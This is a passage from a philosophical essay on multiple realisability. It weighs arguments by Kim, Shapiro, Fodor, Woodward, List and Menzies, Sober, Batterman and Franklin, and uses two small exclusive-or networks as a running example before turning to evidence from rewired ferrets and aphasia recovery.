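- *the powers relevant to an effect*: both have the powers that bring about the particular effect that somebody wants to explain
- *their response to input*: every change in the input has the same result in both
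- *their response to damage*: interfering with a part of one has the same result as interfering with the corresponding part of the other

Networks A and B do not share all their powers. Suppose that each unit draws one milliamp while it fires. When both inputs are on, A's two hidden units fire and B's do not, so A draws two milliamps and B draws none. Whether the networks share their *relevant* powers depends on the effect being explained. The difference in current is irrelevant to why both networks keep a staircase light off when both switches are on, but it helps explain why A's battery ran down before B's.

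Realisers can share the powers relevant to one effect without responding in the same way to every input. A single OR unit turns the light on when only the first switch is on, as A and B do. If someone then turns on the second switch, the OR unit leaves the light on, while A and B turn it off. A and B respond in the same way as each other to every input, at least once their units have settled.

Damage separates them. This is what happens if the first hidden unit sticks at 0:

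| Inputs | Both networks, intact | A, first hidden unit stuck at 0 | B, first hidden unit stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first hidden unit in each network sticks at 0, A stops responding altogether, while B still responds when only the second input is on. Pairing the units differently does not remove the mismatch. If A's AND unit sticks at 0, A computes OR, but B does not compute OR when either of its hidden units sticks at 0. Two copies of A, one made from transistors and one from relays, would match unit for unit under this kind of damage, though they would differ in other effects, such as the clicking of the relays.

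### Kim's argument from jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) argued that a property with causally diverse realisers does not belong in scientific laws. Kim's example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they should stop regarding "jade is green" as well confirmed.

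Philosophers call a generalisation *projectible* if the cases we have observed support it for cases we have not. Kim argued that disjunctions can spoil this. If many observed Fs are G, each of them is also an example of something that is "F or H" and is G. If such examples confirmed that everything that is F or H is G, they would also confirm that all Hs are G, even though nobody had observed an H. Any kind can be described as a disjunction, since we can divide emeralds, for example, into African and non-African ones. Kim replied that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the way that induction requires, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not.

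Kim thought that pain might be like jade. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. The law holds in humans because of how human brains are wired. If Martian pain has a very different physical basis, the human evidence gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim also gave a more direct argument:

1. Science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, so members of a kind have similar powers.
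2. Each instance of a mental property has exactly the causal powers of its realiser on that occasion.
3. The realisers of a multiply realised mental property have diverse causal powers.
4. So the instances of such a property do not form a scientific kind.

Kim called the second step the Causal Inheritance Principle, and thought that anyone who denied it would have to accept powers that "magically emerge" at a higher level. If the argument is sound, psychology splits into human psychology, reptile psychology and so on, each reducible to the physiology of the creatures it covers. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly holds that if psychological terms name multiply realised functional properties, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes Kim as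 reversing the usual argument, so that physicalists who believe in multiple realisability must either deny that mental types are genuine properties or accept some form of reduction.

Suppose an engineer tests a thousand copies of network A and finds that, in every copy, the staircase light works from both switches and the output stays at 0 if the first hidden unit sticks at 0. The engineer might generalise both findings to all networks that compute exclusive-or. The finding about the light is true of B, but the finding about the stuck unit is not. So Kim's example gives a good reason not to assume that findings carry over from one realiser to another, but it doesn't show that none do.

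### Shapiro and Klein on common laws

A sceptic could reply that the finding about the light carries over only because it is practically part of the definition of exclusive-or. Kim noted something similar about pain on some versions of functionalism. If a psychological theory defines all its terms together, humans and Martians can share a mental state only if the whole theory, including any law about anxiety, is true of both.

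Lawrence Shapiro framed this sort of worry as a dilemma in 2000. Realisers that do not differ in causally relevant ways are not a case of multiple realisation. If they do differ, they seem to belong to different kinds, and we should expect few laws beyond near-truisms to be true of both. Waiter's corkscrews and winged corkscrews both remove corks, but what an engineer learns about the hinges of one may be useless for the other.

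The dilemma is also a problem for Shapiro. Rosenberg (2001) points out in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* that Shapiro wanted to protect biology, psychology and the social sciences from the consequences of denying that multiple realisation is common. But the usual defence of these sciences' autonomy depends on multiple realisation being common, so Shapiro needs another reason to think that classifying things by function has scientific value.

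Some common truths are more informative than "corkscrews remove corks". Suppose the engineer feeds the output of one exclusive-or network, together with a third switch, into another such network. The final output is 1 when an odd number of switches are on, so a light can be controlled from all three floors of a house. This works with two copies of A, two of B or one of each, and the engineer can extend it to any number of switches. Shapiro could say that this is mathematics rather than a law of nature. It still helps to explain why the light works, and the explanation does not mention the hidden units. (Explaining why each network computes exclusive-or in the first place is a different task.)

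Colin Klein made a related point in 2008 using the example of brittleness. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but findings about brittle steel do not generally apply to brittle glass. For instance, hydrogen can make strong steel brittle, but knowing this is of very little use to a glassmaker. Klein concluded that multiply realised kinds are scientifically suspect, and that many terms that seem to name such kinds instead describe idealised models.

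The example is a good one, though some findings about brittle materials also apply to other materials, with some adjustment. In the 1920s A. A. Griffith explained that glass breaks under much less stress than its chemical bonds should withstand because stress concentrates at the tips of tiny cracks. Engineers later extended this explanation to metals, but they had to add a term for the energy that metal absorbs as it deforms.

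### Fodor's reply to Kim

Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that pain is not like jade. Being jade is being jadeite or nephrite, so it is a disjunctive property. On a functionalist view, pain has many possible realisers but is not the disjunction of them, so whether findings about pain carry over from one realiser to another is an empirical question. Kim had anticipated part of this reply, and argued that the property of having one of several properties is the same as their disjunction. Block's example of the colour of the sky suggests that this claim is open to doubt.

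Fodor's positive evidence was the success of the special sciences. He wrote, in a passage Callender and Cohen quote, that complicated events at the smallest scale "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties". Callender and Cohen give the example of Malthus's law of population growth. For rabbits, the law depends on the laws of physics and the initial arrangement of a great many particles, so the rabbits, or their particles, can seem to be conspiring to obey it.

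Fodor did not explain how this happens. In *Why is there anything except physics?*, Loewer (2009) finds that Fodor wavers between two ideas of autonomy. One is that scientists could not work out the special sciences' laws from physics, and the other is that the laws themselves are somehow independent of physics. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro argue that multiple realisation is not widespread, so it cannot be what makes the special sciences autonomous.

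Their criticism of Fodor's general claim is fair, since the existence of stable laws does not show how varied their realisers are. But one clear case in which varied realisers produce the same effect would refute Kim's general argument, though Fodor had no test for identifying such cases.

### Conditional irrelevance

James Woodward has proposed a test that uses the notion of an intervention from his theory of causation. Let U be an upper-level variable, L a lower-level variable that describes its realisers, and E an effect. L is irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if and only if:

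1. some intervention on U changes E
2. some intervention on L changes E
3. for any value u of U, and any values l and l′ of L that realise u, E is the same whether someone sets L to l or to l′

An example from List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, illustrates conditional irrelevance. Patients receive 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 milligrams of a drug, and recover if and only if the dose is at least 150. Let U be whether the dose is at least 150 and L the exact dose. Changing L can change whether a patient recovers. But L is conditionally irrelevant given U, because patients recover at both 150 and 200 and don't recover at 0, 50 or 100. If U were instead whether the dose is *more than 50*, L would still matter given U, because 100 and 150 are both more than 50 but patients recover only at the Higher of those two doses.

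List and Menzies use the example to show that causes must make a difference to their effects. On their account, F makes a difference to G if and only if two counterfactuals are true:

F □→ G and ¬F □→ ¬G

The arrow means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The first counterfactual is true if G holds in all the closest possible situations in which F holds, where "closest" means most similar to the actual one in the respects that matter. For a patient who took 150 milligrams and recovered:

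| Candidate cause | Do all similar patients with it recover? | Do all similar patients without it stay ill? | Makes the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose of more than 50 mg | no, 100 mg is not enough | yes | no |
| A dose of at least 150 mg | yes | yes | yes |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | yes | no, 200 mg also works | no |

A dose of exactly 150 milligrams was sufficient for recovery, but it was not the difference-maker. Kim would object that a real cause produces its effect, and that a difference-maker need not do this. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly, and that understanding it as sufficiency gives the wrong results. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for him not to become pregnant, but it is not the reason he doesn't.

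### When the realiser is not the difference-maker

The main result applies this test to a higher-level property M, its actual realiser N and an effect E. Suppose that M makes a difference to E. Then N does *not* make a difference to E if and only if E occurs in at least one of the closest situations without N in which M is still present. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. The proof is short:

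- M and N are both actually present, and whatever has N has M, so the closest situations with N are among the closest situations with M. E occurs in all of them.
- So N makes a difference to E if and only if E is absent from all the closest situations without N.
- Some of these situations may lack M as well. E is absent from those, because M makes a difference to it.
- That leaves the closest situations that have M without N. If E occurs in any of them, N is not a difference-maker. If it occurs in none, both M and N are.

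Their example is an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach for things, and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy. They used average firing rates, and many patterns of firing in individual neurons give the same average. If one pattern had not occurred, another with the same average could have occurred instead, and the monkey would still have reached. So the intention, rather than the exact pattern, caused the reach. Conversely, if only one of the patterns led to some very specific movement, that pattern would exclude the intention as the movement's cause.

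The networks make it possible to check which alternatives matter. Suppose an engineer connects network A to a tester, which tries all four pairs of inputs and turns on a green lamp if every output is right. Computing exclusive-or clearly makes a difference to the lamp. (The network's outputs would not do as the effect, because Woodward also requires that we could set the cause and the effect independently. Someone can break the lamp without affecting the network, but nobody can make the network's outputs wrong while it still computes exclusive-or.)

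Whether the realiser also makes a difference depends on how we describe it. Suppose N is A's having exactly the weights and thresholds it has. A very similar network without N might have a weight of 1.01 instead of 1 on one of the OR unit's inputs. It would still compute exclusive-or and the lamp would still come on, so N is not a difference-maker.

Suppose instead that N is A's having units that compute its three functions. The smallest change is then to replace one unit with one that computes a different function. Each of the three units could compute any of thirteen other functions, so there are 39 such changes, and every one stops the network from computing exclusive-or. If these are the closest alternatives, computing exclusive-or and having those three units both make a difference to the lamp. But if the engineer would have used B had A not been available, the closest alternative is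 B, and the lamp would have come on anyway.

List and Menzies accept that the standard of similarity varies with context. They suggest that downwards exclusion will be the normal case in the special sciences, because there we usually expect a causal claim to survive changes in how the cause is realised. In *The chances of higher-level causation*, Kertész (2019) objects that they tacitly treat a property and its realisers like red and its shades. If a crimson target were not crimson, it would probably be another shade of red, but in general the closest alternative to a realiser need not be another realiser of the same property. Kertész concludes that higher-level properties exclude their realisers less often than List and Menzies think, and that both may often be causes. The 39 altered networks support this conclusion.

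### Swapping realisers

Woodward's test requires the effect to be the same whichever realiser is present. Temperature passes this test. If two gases at the same temperature mix without reacting, the thermometer reading does not change. But functional properties may seem bound to fail it. If a surgeon replaced the state that realises pain in a human brain with its counterpart from a cyborg, the patient would probably not flinch, because the new part could not communicate with the neurons around it.

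This is right about components. If B's first hidden unit replaces A's, the resulting network outputs 1 only when the first input alone is on, so it no longer computes exclusive-or. But replacing the *whole* of A with B doesn't affect the lamp, because both have the same two inputs and one output. Complete realisers can therefore pass the test even if their parts fail it.

Not all realisers of a property can replace one another. A mouse could not use an elephant's heart, or even its whole circulatory system. Replacement is easiest when realisers connect in the same way to whatever surrounds them, which may be true of pain in different people but is unlikely to be true of pain in people and cyborgs.

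A functionalist could describe the effect more broadly and say that pain causes avoidance behaviour, whether human or Martian. But this risks making shared causes too easy to find, since by the same method one could say that "a hurricane or a fire" causes "a flood or smoke". The functionalist would need an independent reason to think that avoidance behaviour is a real kind of effect.

### How often the higher level wins

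Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, replace these yes-or-no tests with measures. They use entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about a variable's value in bits. For a cause C and effect E, their measure of how badly the two match is

[H(E | C) + H(C | E)] / H(C, E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the effect that remains after someone sets the cause, and the second is the uncertainty about the cause that remains once someone knows the effect. A score of 0 means that each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. They call a cause proportional to the extent that this score is low. They measure a cause's *specificity* separately, as the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes:

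[H(E) − H(E | C)] / H(E)

Suppose the engineer's store contains the same number of copies of A, B, a network that computes OR and a network that computes AND. Only A and B turn on the green lamp.

| Description of the cause | Mismatch | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network computes exclusive-or | 0 | 1 |
| Which of the four networks it is | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether it computes either exclusive-or or OR | 0.79 | 0.31 |

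Gebharter and Eronen's own example has the same structure and gives the same mismatch scores. The higher-level description can match the effect better than the lower-level one, as in the first row, or worse, as in the third. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that we can only learn from evidence how often it matches better. They also doubt that realisers often have exactly the same effects. If a mental state leads to another with a probability of 0.7 under one realiser and 0.69 under a second, the realisers are not causally equivalent, and small differences like this are likely in anything as complicated as a brain. The higher-level description can still sometimes match better, provided the differences are small enough.

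A higher-level property can never be a more specific cause than its realiser. The realiser determines the higher-level property, so anyone who controls the realiser has at least as much control over the effect. The two are equally specific when the realiser is conditionally irrelevant. Gebharter and Eronen take this to show that higher-level causes have no influence beyond that of their realisers, and that higher-level explanations are at best as good as those that cite the realisers. Equal specificity may be enough here, since someone who explains the green lamp by saying that the network computes exclusive-or leaves out nothing that would have affected the lamp.

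Even proportionality may not favour the right level of explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, compares two explanations of why a car crashed on a bend. One contrasts its speed of 50 miles an hour with a safe speed of 20, and the other contrasts speeds above and below 30. In both, each value of the cause goes with a different outcome, so proportionality, strictly defined, gives no reason to prefer either. Franklin-Hall argues that also requiring the cause to cover every possibility leads us to prefer explanations so general that they are almost empty. Shapiro saw much the same problem in laws about corkscrews.

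### Which sense each argument needs

None of the arguments can reasonably require realisers to share *all* their powers. Kim's first step says that members of a kind have similar powers, but even two pieces of jadeite differ in weight, and so in what they can crush. If the step concerns only the powers relevant to a particular law, then A and B belong to the same kind for laws about staircase lights but to different kinds for laws about batteries. Causal inheritance does not change this, because even if each network has exactly the powers of its own structure, the two structures may still share some powers.

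Shapiro and Klein have a stronger case, but it mainly concerns whether realisers respond in the same way to damage and other changes to their internal workings. What makes steel brittle, or how to repair a corkscrew, depends on those workings, so findings about them will often apply to only one realiser. Laws about how intact systems respond to their inputs require only that the realisers respond to those inputs in the same way.

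Fodor requires even less, since a law about one effect requires realisers to share only the powers relevant to that effect. Woodward's test makes this requirement precise and applies it to every realiser that the upper-level variable covers. List and Menzies apply it only to realisers in the closest situations. On their account, a woman's pain can cause her to pull her hand away even if a Martian in pain would do something quite different, because a Martian brain is not among the nearby alternatives to hers. But a drug that stops pain does so by interfering with the pain's realiser, so a doctor may find that what works in one patient doesn't work in another whose pain has a different realiser.

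## Can one property with many realisers itself be explained?

A shared property can explain things, at least when its realisers have the relevant powers in common, but it may itself need explaining. An engineer can explain why network A computes exclusive-or by pointing to A's weights, thresholds and connections, and can do the same for network B. Together, these accounts do little to explain why two networks with such different hidden units compute the same thing, because they establish only that each computes exclusive-or.

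Franklin (2020), in *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?*, distinguishes specificity explanations, which explain how one realiser realises the property, from commonality explanations, which explain why different realisers all realise it. Philosophers disagree about whether reductionists need to give commonality explanations, and whether they can do so in lower-level terms alone.

### Sober on explaining each case separately

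Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, took reductionism to include two claims. One is that a lower-level science can in principle explain every individual event that a higher-level science can. The other is that lower-level laws can explain every higher-level law.

Putnam had challenged the first claim in 1975 with the example of a rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that fits through a square hole one inch across but not a round hole of the same width. Putnam thought that the sizes, shapes and rigidity of the peg and board explain this, and that a description of all their molecules would be a terrible explanation or none at all. Sober replied that explaining too much is different from not explaining. The peg's molecules, unlike its colour, affect whether it fits. Sober considered it a matter of taste whether to prefer a broad explanation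 that covers many pegs or a deep one that covers this peg in detail.

Extra depth can be useful. Suppose that half of all smokers inhale a carcinogen that gives them a 20 per cent risk of lung cancer, and the other half inhale one that gives them a 10 per cent risk. The risk from smoking is the weighted average:

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15

A doctor who knows which carcinogen a patient inhaled can give a better estimate than 15 per cent.

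For laws, Sober proposed a derivation from the laws about each realiser. In the engineer's store, which contains only copies of A, B, an OR network and an AND network, it would run like this:

1. Every copy of A turns on the tester's green lamp, and so does every copy of B.
2. A network in the store computes exclusive-or if and only if it is a copy of A or a copy of B.
3. So every network in the store that computes exclusive-or turns on the lamp.

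Fodor would object that the second line is disjunctive and therefore not a law. Sober answered that the law "water boils above 100°C" also looks disjunctive, since it covers 101°C, 102°C and so on. He granted that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas different realisers may work in different ways, but he didn't see why this should matter.

The derivation shows that the generalisation about the lamp is true, but it doesn't explain why the realisers, A and B, agree. The derivation would be the same if their agreement were a coincidence.

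### Ross on causal heterogeneity

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objects that Sober considered single events, whereas Putnam and Fodor were concerned with types. One carcinogen may explain why one patient has lung cancer, but it explains only some of the cases in a population. With the numbers above, the first carcinogen would cause cancer in 20 of 200 smokers and the second in another 10. Removing the first carcinogen would prevent 20 of these 30 cases, while stopping everyone from smoking would prevent all 30. Ross concludes that smoking is objectively the better explanation of lung cancer in the population.

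The criticism is only partly fair, because Sober's derivation does concern types, and he never suggested that one carcinogen could explain every case. But Ross also argues that a list of all the lower-level causes would be a poor explanation, and her medical examples make this fairly convincing.

One example is retinitis pigmentosa, a disease of the retina that any one of 75 to 300 mutations can cause. Ross calls this causal heterogeneity, meaning that different instances of the same effect have different causes. Scientists rarely explain such a disease by listing every mutation. The list would not show why so many mutations lead to the same disease, and a single shared cause would be more useful because doctors could treat every patient by targeting it. Woodward's theory also seems to require intervening on a disjunction of 300 causes, and it is unclear what that would mean.

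Researchers can explain why different mutations all make patients lose their sight by a "final common pathway", in which each mutation leads to the death of photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells in the retina. The mutations are different causes of this cell death, not different realisers of it. By contrast, inhaling any of the carcinogens in cigarette smoke is a way of smoking, so it does realise smoking.

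Ross thinks the unifying cause may be a gene product, an event in cells or something at a higher level such as a brain circuit, so neither reductionists nor their opponents are right about every case. This seems correct, but it partly supports reductionism, because the death of photoreceptors is a cellular event that explains a disease of the whole person. Causal heterogeneity makes it hard to explain the disease by particular mutations, but not by the person's parts in general.

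### Batterman's demand

Robert Batterman was the first to complain that a list doesn't show why different things behave alike. In a 2014 preprint, *Reduction and Multiple Realizability*, he argued that the debate around Sober's paper misses the point of multiple realisability. In *Autonomy of Theories* (2017), he describes the problem as explaining how systems that differ radically at small scales can behave identically, or nearly so, at large ones. Fluid mechanics, for example, treats fluids as continuous, with no mention of molecules, yet predicts their behaviour extremely well.

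Batterman's model for a good answer is the explanation of what physicists call universality. If a liquid and its vapour are heated together in a sealed container, their densities become more alike, and at a critical temperature T_c they become equal. Just below that temperature, the difference in density is roughly proportional to

(T_c − T)^β

where β is about 0.33. Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore roughly halves the difference. Fluids with very different molecules have the same β. So do certain magnets, which lose their magnetisation in the same way as they warm up.

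Physicists explain this with a method called the renormalisation group. They replace each small group of neighbouring particles with one averaged block, work out how the blocks interact, and then group the blocks in turn. As they repeat the procedure, most of the quantities that distinguish one fluid from another shrink towards zero, so systems that started out different end up with the same description. This shows why the molecular differences do not affect β, which deriving β separately for water and carbon dioxide would not show.

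Batterman concludes that such explanations are not reductive, because they work across several scales rather than deriving everything from the lowest level. Franklin disagrees. The procedure begins with interactions between particles, so a reductionist could arguably accept the result, but people who say that a reduction must mention only particles will agree with Batterman.

Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, connects the problem with conditional irrelevance. Once we know a fluid's pressure, density and velocity, further facts about its molecules make no difference to much of its large-scale behaviour. This independence is a matter of degree. The equations for water and oil have the same form, but they include the fluid's viscosity, which depends on its molecules.

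Woodward also points out that multiple realisation does not guarantee this kind of independence. If the same psychological laws held for both humans and silicon Martians, but only when every detail of their brains was exactly right, the laws would have two realisations. Yet the slightest change in either kind of brain would make the laws fail, so psychologists would constantly need to consult neuroscience. An explanation of why details do not matter must therefore cover variation within each kind of realiser as well as differences between kinds.

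### Franklin's answer

Franklin agrees with Batterman that Sober left something unexplained, but thinks reductionists can explain it in two steps. They have to identify what the realisers share, and then show that the remaining differences do not affect the property. Both steps must use only lower-level facts.

Franklin's example is the ability of the alkali metals, such as lithium, sodium and potassium, to conduct electricity. The first step identifies two things that they share:

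- Each atom has a single electron in its outer shell, which needs little energy to detach.
- The atoms form a regular lattice. The detached electrons spread through it as a cloud, and because the lattice repeats regularly, it exerts no net force on them. When someone applies an electric field, the electrons drift along it and form a current.

The second step deals with the differences:

- A lithium atom has two inner electrons and a potassium atom has eighteen. In both metals these electrons fill their shells, and filled shells are stable, so at low temperatures the inner electrons stay where they are.
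- The nuclei have different numbers of protons and neutrons. But the detached electrons move through a regular lattice in both metals, and the regularity is what lets them flow.

Each metal may need its own version of the second step, since the lattices may differ somewhat. The explanation is also limited because the inner electrons may start to matter at high temperatures.

This is a good explanation of why the alkali metals all conduct, but not of how well each one does. Lithium has about twice the resistivity of sodium, so they share only the fairly general property of being good conductors. The explanation also becomes less informative if we apply it to more materials. Magnesium atoms have two outer electrons rather than one, and salt water conducts by the movement of ions. All these materials contain charged particles that are free to move, but saying so is close to saying that they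 conduct. Franklin restricts the example to alkali metals for simplicity, and does not claim that every case of multiple realisation has a reductive explanation.

Franklin's two steps also work for networks A and B. A single threshold unit fails because the four inputs lie at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In both networks, the hidden units produce the same pattern for two opposite corners. The output unit therefore receives three different patterns instead of four, and a straight line can separate any one from the other two.

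Network A merges the two corners that should give 1, and network B merges the two that should give 0. This difference doesn't affect the networks' output because the output unit can have whatever weights and threshold it needs to separate the right pattern from the others.

All sixteen of the networks that Bland found must merge two corners like this. If the two hidden units produced four different patterns, each would have to fire for exactly two of the four input combinations. A threshold unit can only do this by copying or reversing one of the two input values, so the output unit would still have to compute the original function. The agreement between A and B is therefore not a coincidence, and what their units do explains it entirely.

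### Many parameters and few outputs

Research on neural circuits suggests a more general reason to expect many realisers. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* that a regular pyloric rhythm can be described by a few quantities, such as its period and the fraction of each cycle that a neuron spends firing. The circuit that produces the rhythm has many more parameters. If a circuit has more parameters than outputs, the parameters can vary independently, and the outputs depend on them continuously, then some different combinations of parameters must give the same outputs.

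A simple model of a cell shows how this works with two parameters. When something briefly disturbs the cell's voltage, the disturbance dies away at a rate that depends on the cell's capacitance C (how much charge it stores for a given voltage) and its leak conductance g (how easily charge escapes). The time constant, τ, is the time that the disturbance takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its initial size:

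τ = C / g

τ is in milliseconds when C is in picofarads and g is in nanosiemens. The last column of the table shows how much a steady current of 0.1 nanoamps changes the voltage. This second output depends only on g.

| Cell | C | g | τ | Voltage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 10 ms | 10 mV |
| Second | 200 | 20 | 10 ms | 5 mV |
| Third | 100 | 20 | 5 ms | 5 mV |

The first and second cells have exactly the same time constant, as does every other cell in which C is ten times g. On a graph of C against g, these cells lie on a straight line. But if we specify both outputs, only one combination of parameters is possible, because the voltage change determines g, and g and τ then determine C.

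When a model has more parameters than outputs, the parameter combinations that give a particular set of outputs usually form a space whose dimension is at least the number of parameters minus the number of outputs. The pyloric model that Gonçalves and colleagues studied had 31 parameters, and they described each rhythm by 18 features. If the model can produce a rhythm, we should therefore expect the circuits that produce it to form a space of at least 13 dimensions.

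Counting dimensions explains why there are many solutions if there are any, but not why there are any. Most of the pyloric circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated did not produce a good rhythm. Counting dimensions also cannot show that the solutions differ in kind, and the first and second cells work in the same way with different parameter values.

The argument also fails if the parameters cannot vary independently. If every cell had a capacitance of 100 picofarads, each time constant would correspond to a single conductance. Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that leaving out a dimension can still be helpful in such cases. His example is colour, which varies in hue, saturation and brightness. "Having a hue" leaves out the last two, but it is no more general than "having a colour", because whatever has one has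 the other. Similarly, a physiologist could cite τ alone to explain why a cell blurs together two signals a millisecond apart, even if only one combination of C and g ever gave that τ. Some benefits of a higher-level explanation may therefore not depend on multiple realisation.

### Generalised components

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that mechanistic explanations normally leave details out. Some details are irrelevant to the phenomenon, some are unknown, and there may be too many to include. Mechanists can use this argument to reply to the objection that they cannot give commonality explanations because they explain things by the details of particular mechanisms.

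In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes proposes a rule for what to leave out. The example is a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Its sum output is the exclusive-or of the two digits, and its carry output is 1 only when both digits are 1. Craver and colleagues' matched experiments would identify transistors as components of one half-adder and vacuum tubes as components of an older one, but they would not identify anything the two have in common.

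Fuentes therefore also requires such devices to be described in terms of generalised basic components, which are the same across a whole class of mechanisms. For digital circuits, these can be logic gates such as OR and AND. Two mechanisms described this way are of the same type if they have the same generalised components, performing the same activities and interacting in the same way. By this standard, copies of network A made from transistors and from relays share a mechanism, but A and B do not, because their hidden units do different things. A and B share the property of computing exclusive-or, but Fuentes regards such a property as something for a mechanism to explain, not as a mechanism itself.

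Some critics reply that an explanation without physical details is only a sketch of a mechanism. Fuentes answers that all mechanistic explanations leave something out. Neuroscientists who say that the hippocampus helps to encode memories, for example, do not mean one particular person's hippocampus. This answers the general complaint well, but calling both a transistor circuit and a relay circuit an OR gate completes only the first of Franklin's steps. We also need to know why their physical differences do not affect the result.

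Engineers can explain how physically different devices share the same digital behaviour. A standard family of transistor chips treats any input below 0.8 volts as 0 and any above 2 volts as 1, while its own outputs are below 0.4 volts or above 2.4 volts. Each gate therefore corrects small errors in the signals it receives. A relay does much the same because its contacts are either open or closed. The physical details become irrelevant for different reasons in the two devices, which Franklin's account allows.

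The rule still leaves some choice about how to describe a mechanism. Fuentes accepts that generalised components depend on the formalism, since one can describe a digital computation either as an arrangement of gates or as a grid of cells that follow simple rules. Two devices might then have the same mechanism under one description and different mechanisms under another.

### Whether the realisers were different after all

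If shared features explain why two things have the same property, the two things may never have differed in a relevant way. Shapiro's test, which counts only causally relevant differences, could imply this. Franklin objects that multiple realisation would then be inexplicable by definition, since any case would stop counting as multiple realisation once someone explained it. Woodward similarly holds that shared structure explains multiple realisation rather than ruling it out.

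This objection is a little too strong. Polger and Shapiro count waiter's and winged corkscrews as different realisations, although the same theory of levers applies to both. They can therefore accept some explanations that appeal to common features, as long as the realisers still work differently.

Lithium and potassium do not seem to differ in this way. Detached outer electrons carry the current in both, and the inner electrons that distinguish the two metals play almost no part, so Shapiro has good reason to count them as one realisation of conductivity. In A and B, by contrast, the computation depends on the features that differ. A computes exclusive-or by merging one pair of corners and B by merging the other, and neither would succeed if its hidden units merged nothing. Although the common explanation shows that A and B are causally equivalent in their responses to input, they may still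 respond differently to damage.

Franklin would still count lithium and potassium as two realisers, because no realistic process turns one metal into the other. When a system can change from one state to another and keep the property, Franklin calls the property robust. For example, the pressure of carbon dioxide is robust because it can stay the same while the molecules move around, but pressure is multiply realised in carbon dioxide and neon.

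This distinction prevents every small variation from counting as a new realisation, but it gives odd results for circuits that change themselves. Neurons constantly replace their ion channels, so a crab's circuit might gradually move from one working set of conductances to a very different one, and the rhythm would then count as robust rather than multiply realised. The same would be true of exclusive-or if a training procedure could turn network A into network B. But whether A can turn into B does not affect how either computes exclusive-or, so Shapiro's question about how the realisers work seems a better guide to whether they are different.

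## Are mental properties multiply realised?

Putnam conjectured that at least one mental state has different physical realisers in different animals, but gave no measurements. Researchers have since collected evidence on several possible cases. Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that anyone who claims to have found a real case must show that the physical states differ in kind and that the mental property is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a critic can attack either claim in any given case. The evidence is usually much better for one claim than for the other.

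### Rewired ferrets

In 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur described ferrets whose visual nerve fibres they had redirected, early in development, to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, though less well than normally wired ferrets, so their auditory cortex seemed to be performing the function of visual cortex.

Shapiro argued in 2008 that this is not multiple realisation by either of two standards. The first requires the two groups to have exactly the same visual abilities, which they plainly don't. The second requires only similar abilities, but the differences between the brains must then explain more than the differences in vision, and Shapiro thought that they explained nothing more.

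The second part of this argument is less convincing than the first. The rewired and normal ferrets share some visual abilities, which depend on auditory cortex in the rewired ferrets and visual cortex in the normal ones. If visual input makes auditory cortex develop the same organisation as visual cortex, both groups have the same kind of realiser in different places. But if auditory cortex analyses images by another method, the shared abilities are multiply realised, even though the rewired ferrets see less well overall.

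### Recovery after brain damage

A stroke in the left half of the brain can cause aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language. Some patients partly recover, and areas on the right become active during language tasks that used to involve mostly the left. Endicott argued in 1993 that this plasticity is a serious problem for the identity theory, which holds that mental states are brain states. Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, argue that such plasticity supports the theory.

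They describe recovery in three stages. Just after the stroke, language tasks produce almost no activity on either side of the brain. Over the next six months, areas on the right become active. The connections there existed before the stroke, but the left side inhibited them, and the damage removes the inhibition. Later, surviving areas on the left may resume their earlier function while activity on the right declines. Patients recover best when this happens, and some researchers think that continued reliance on the right side hinders recovery.

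Maimon and Hemmo conclude that no new kind of mechanism appears at any stage. When the left side recovers, the same tissue supports the same ability as before. When the right side takes over, it uses connections that were already there, and the patient's language remains limited.

The point about limited language is strong, because a patient who speaks with great difficulty may not have regained the same ability. The point about existing connections is weaker, because the areas on the right may have existed all along without doing much to realise language. A hospital's emergency generator also exists before a power cut, but until then the hospital gets its electricity from the grid. The areas on the right might still be the same kind of realiser as those on the left, but only if they work in the same way.

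Maimon and Hemmo also set a very high standard for multiple realisation, requiring that the realisers share no relevant physical property. Waiter's and winged corkscrews would not meet it, because both use levers. Franklin objects to Shapiro that such a standard makes multiple realisation inexplicable by definition, and the objection applies here too.

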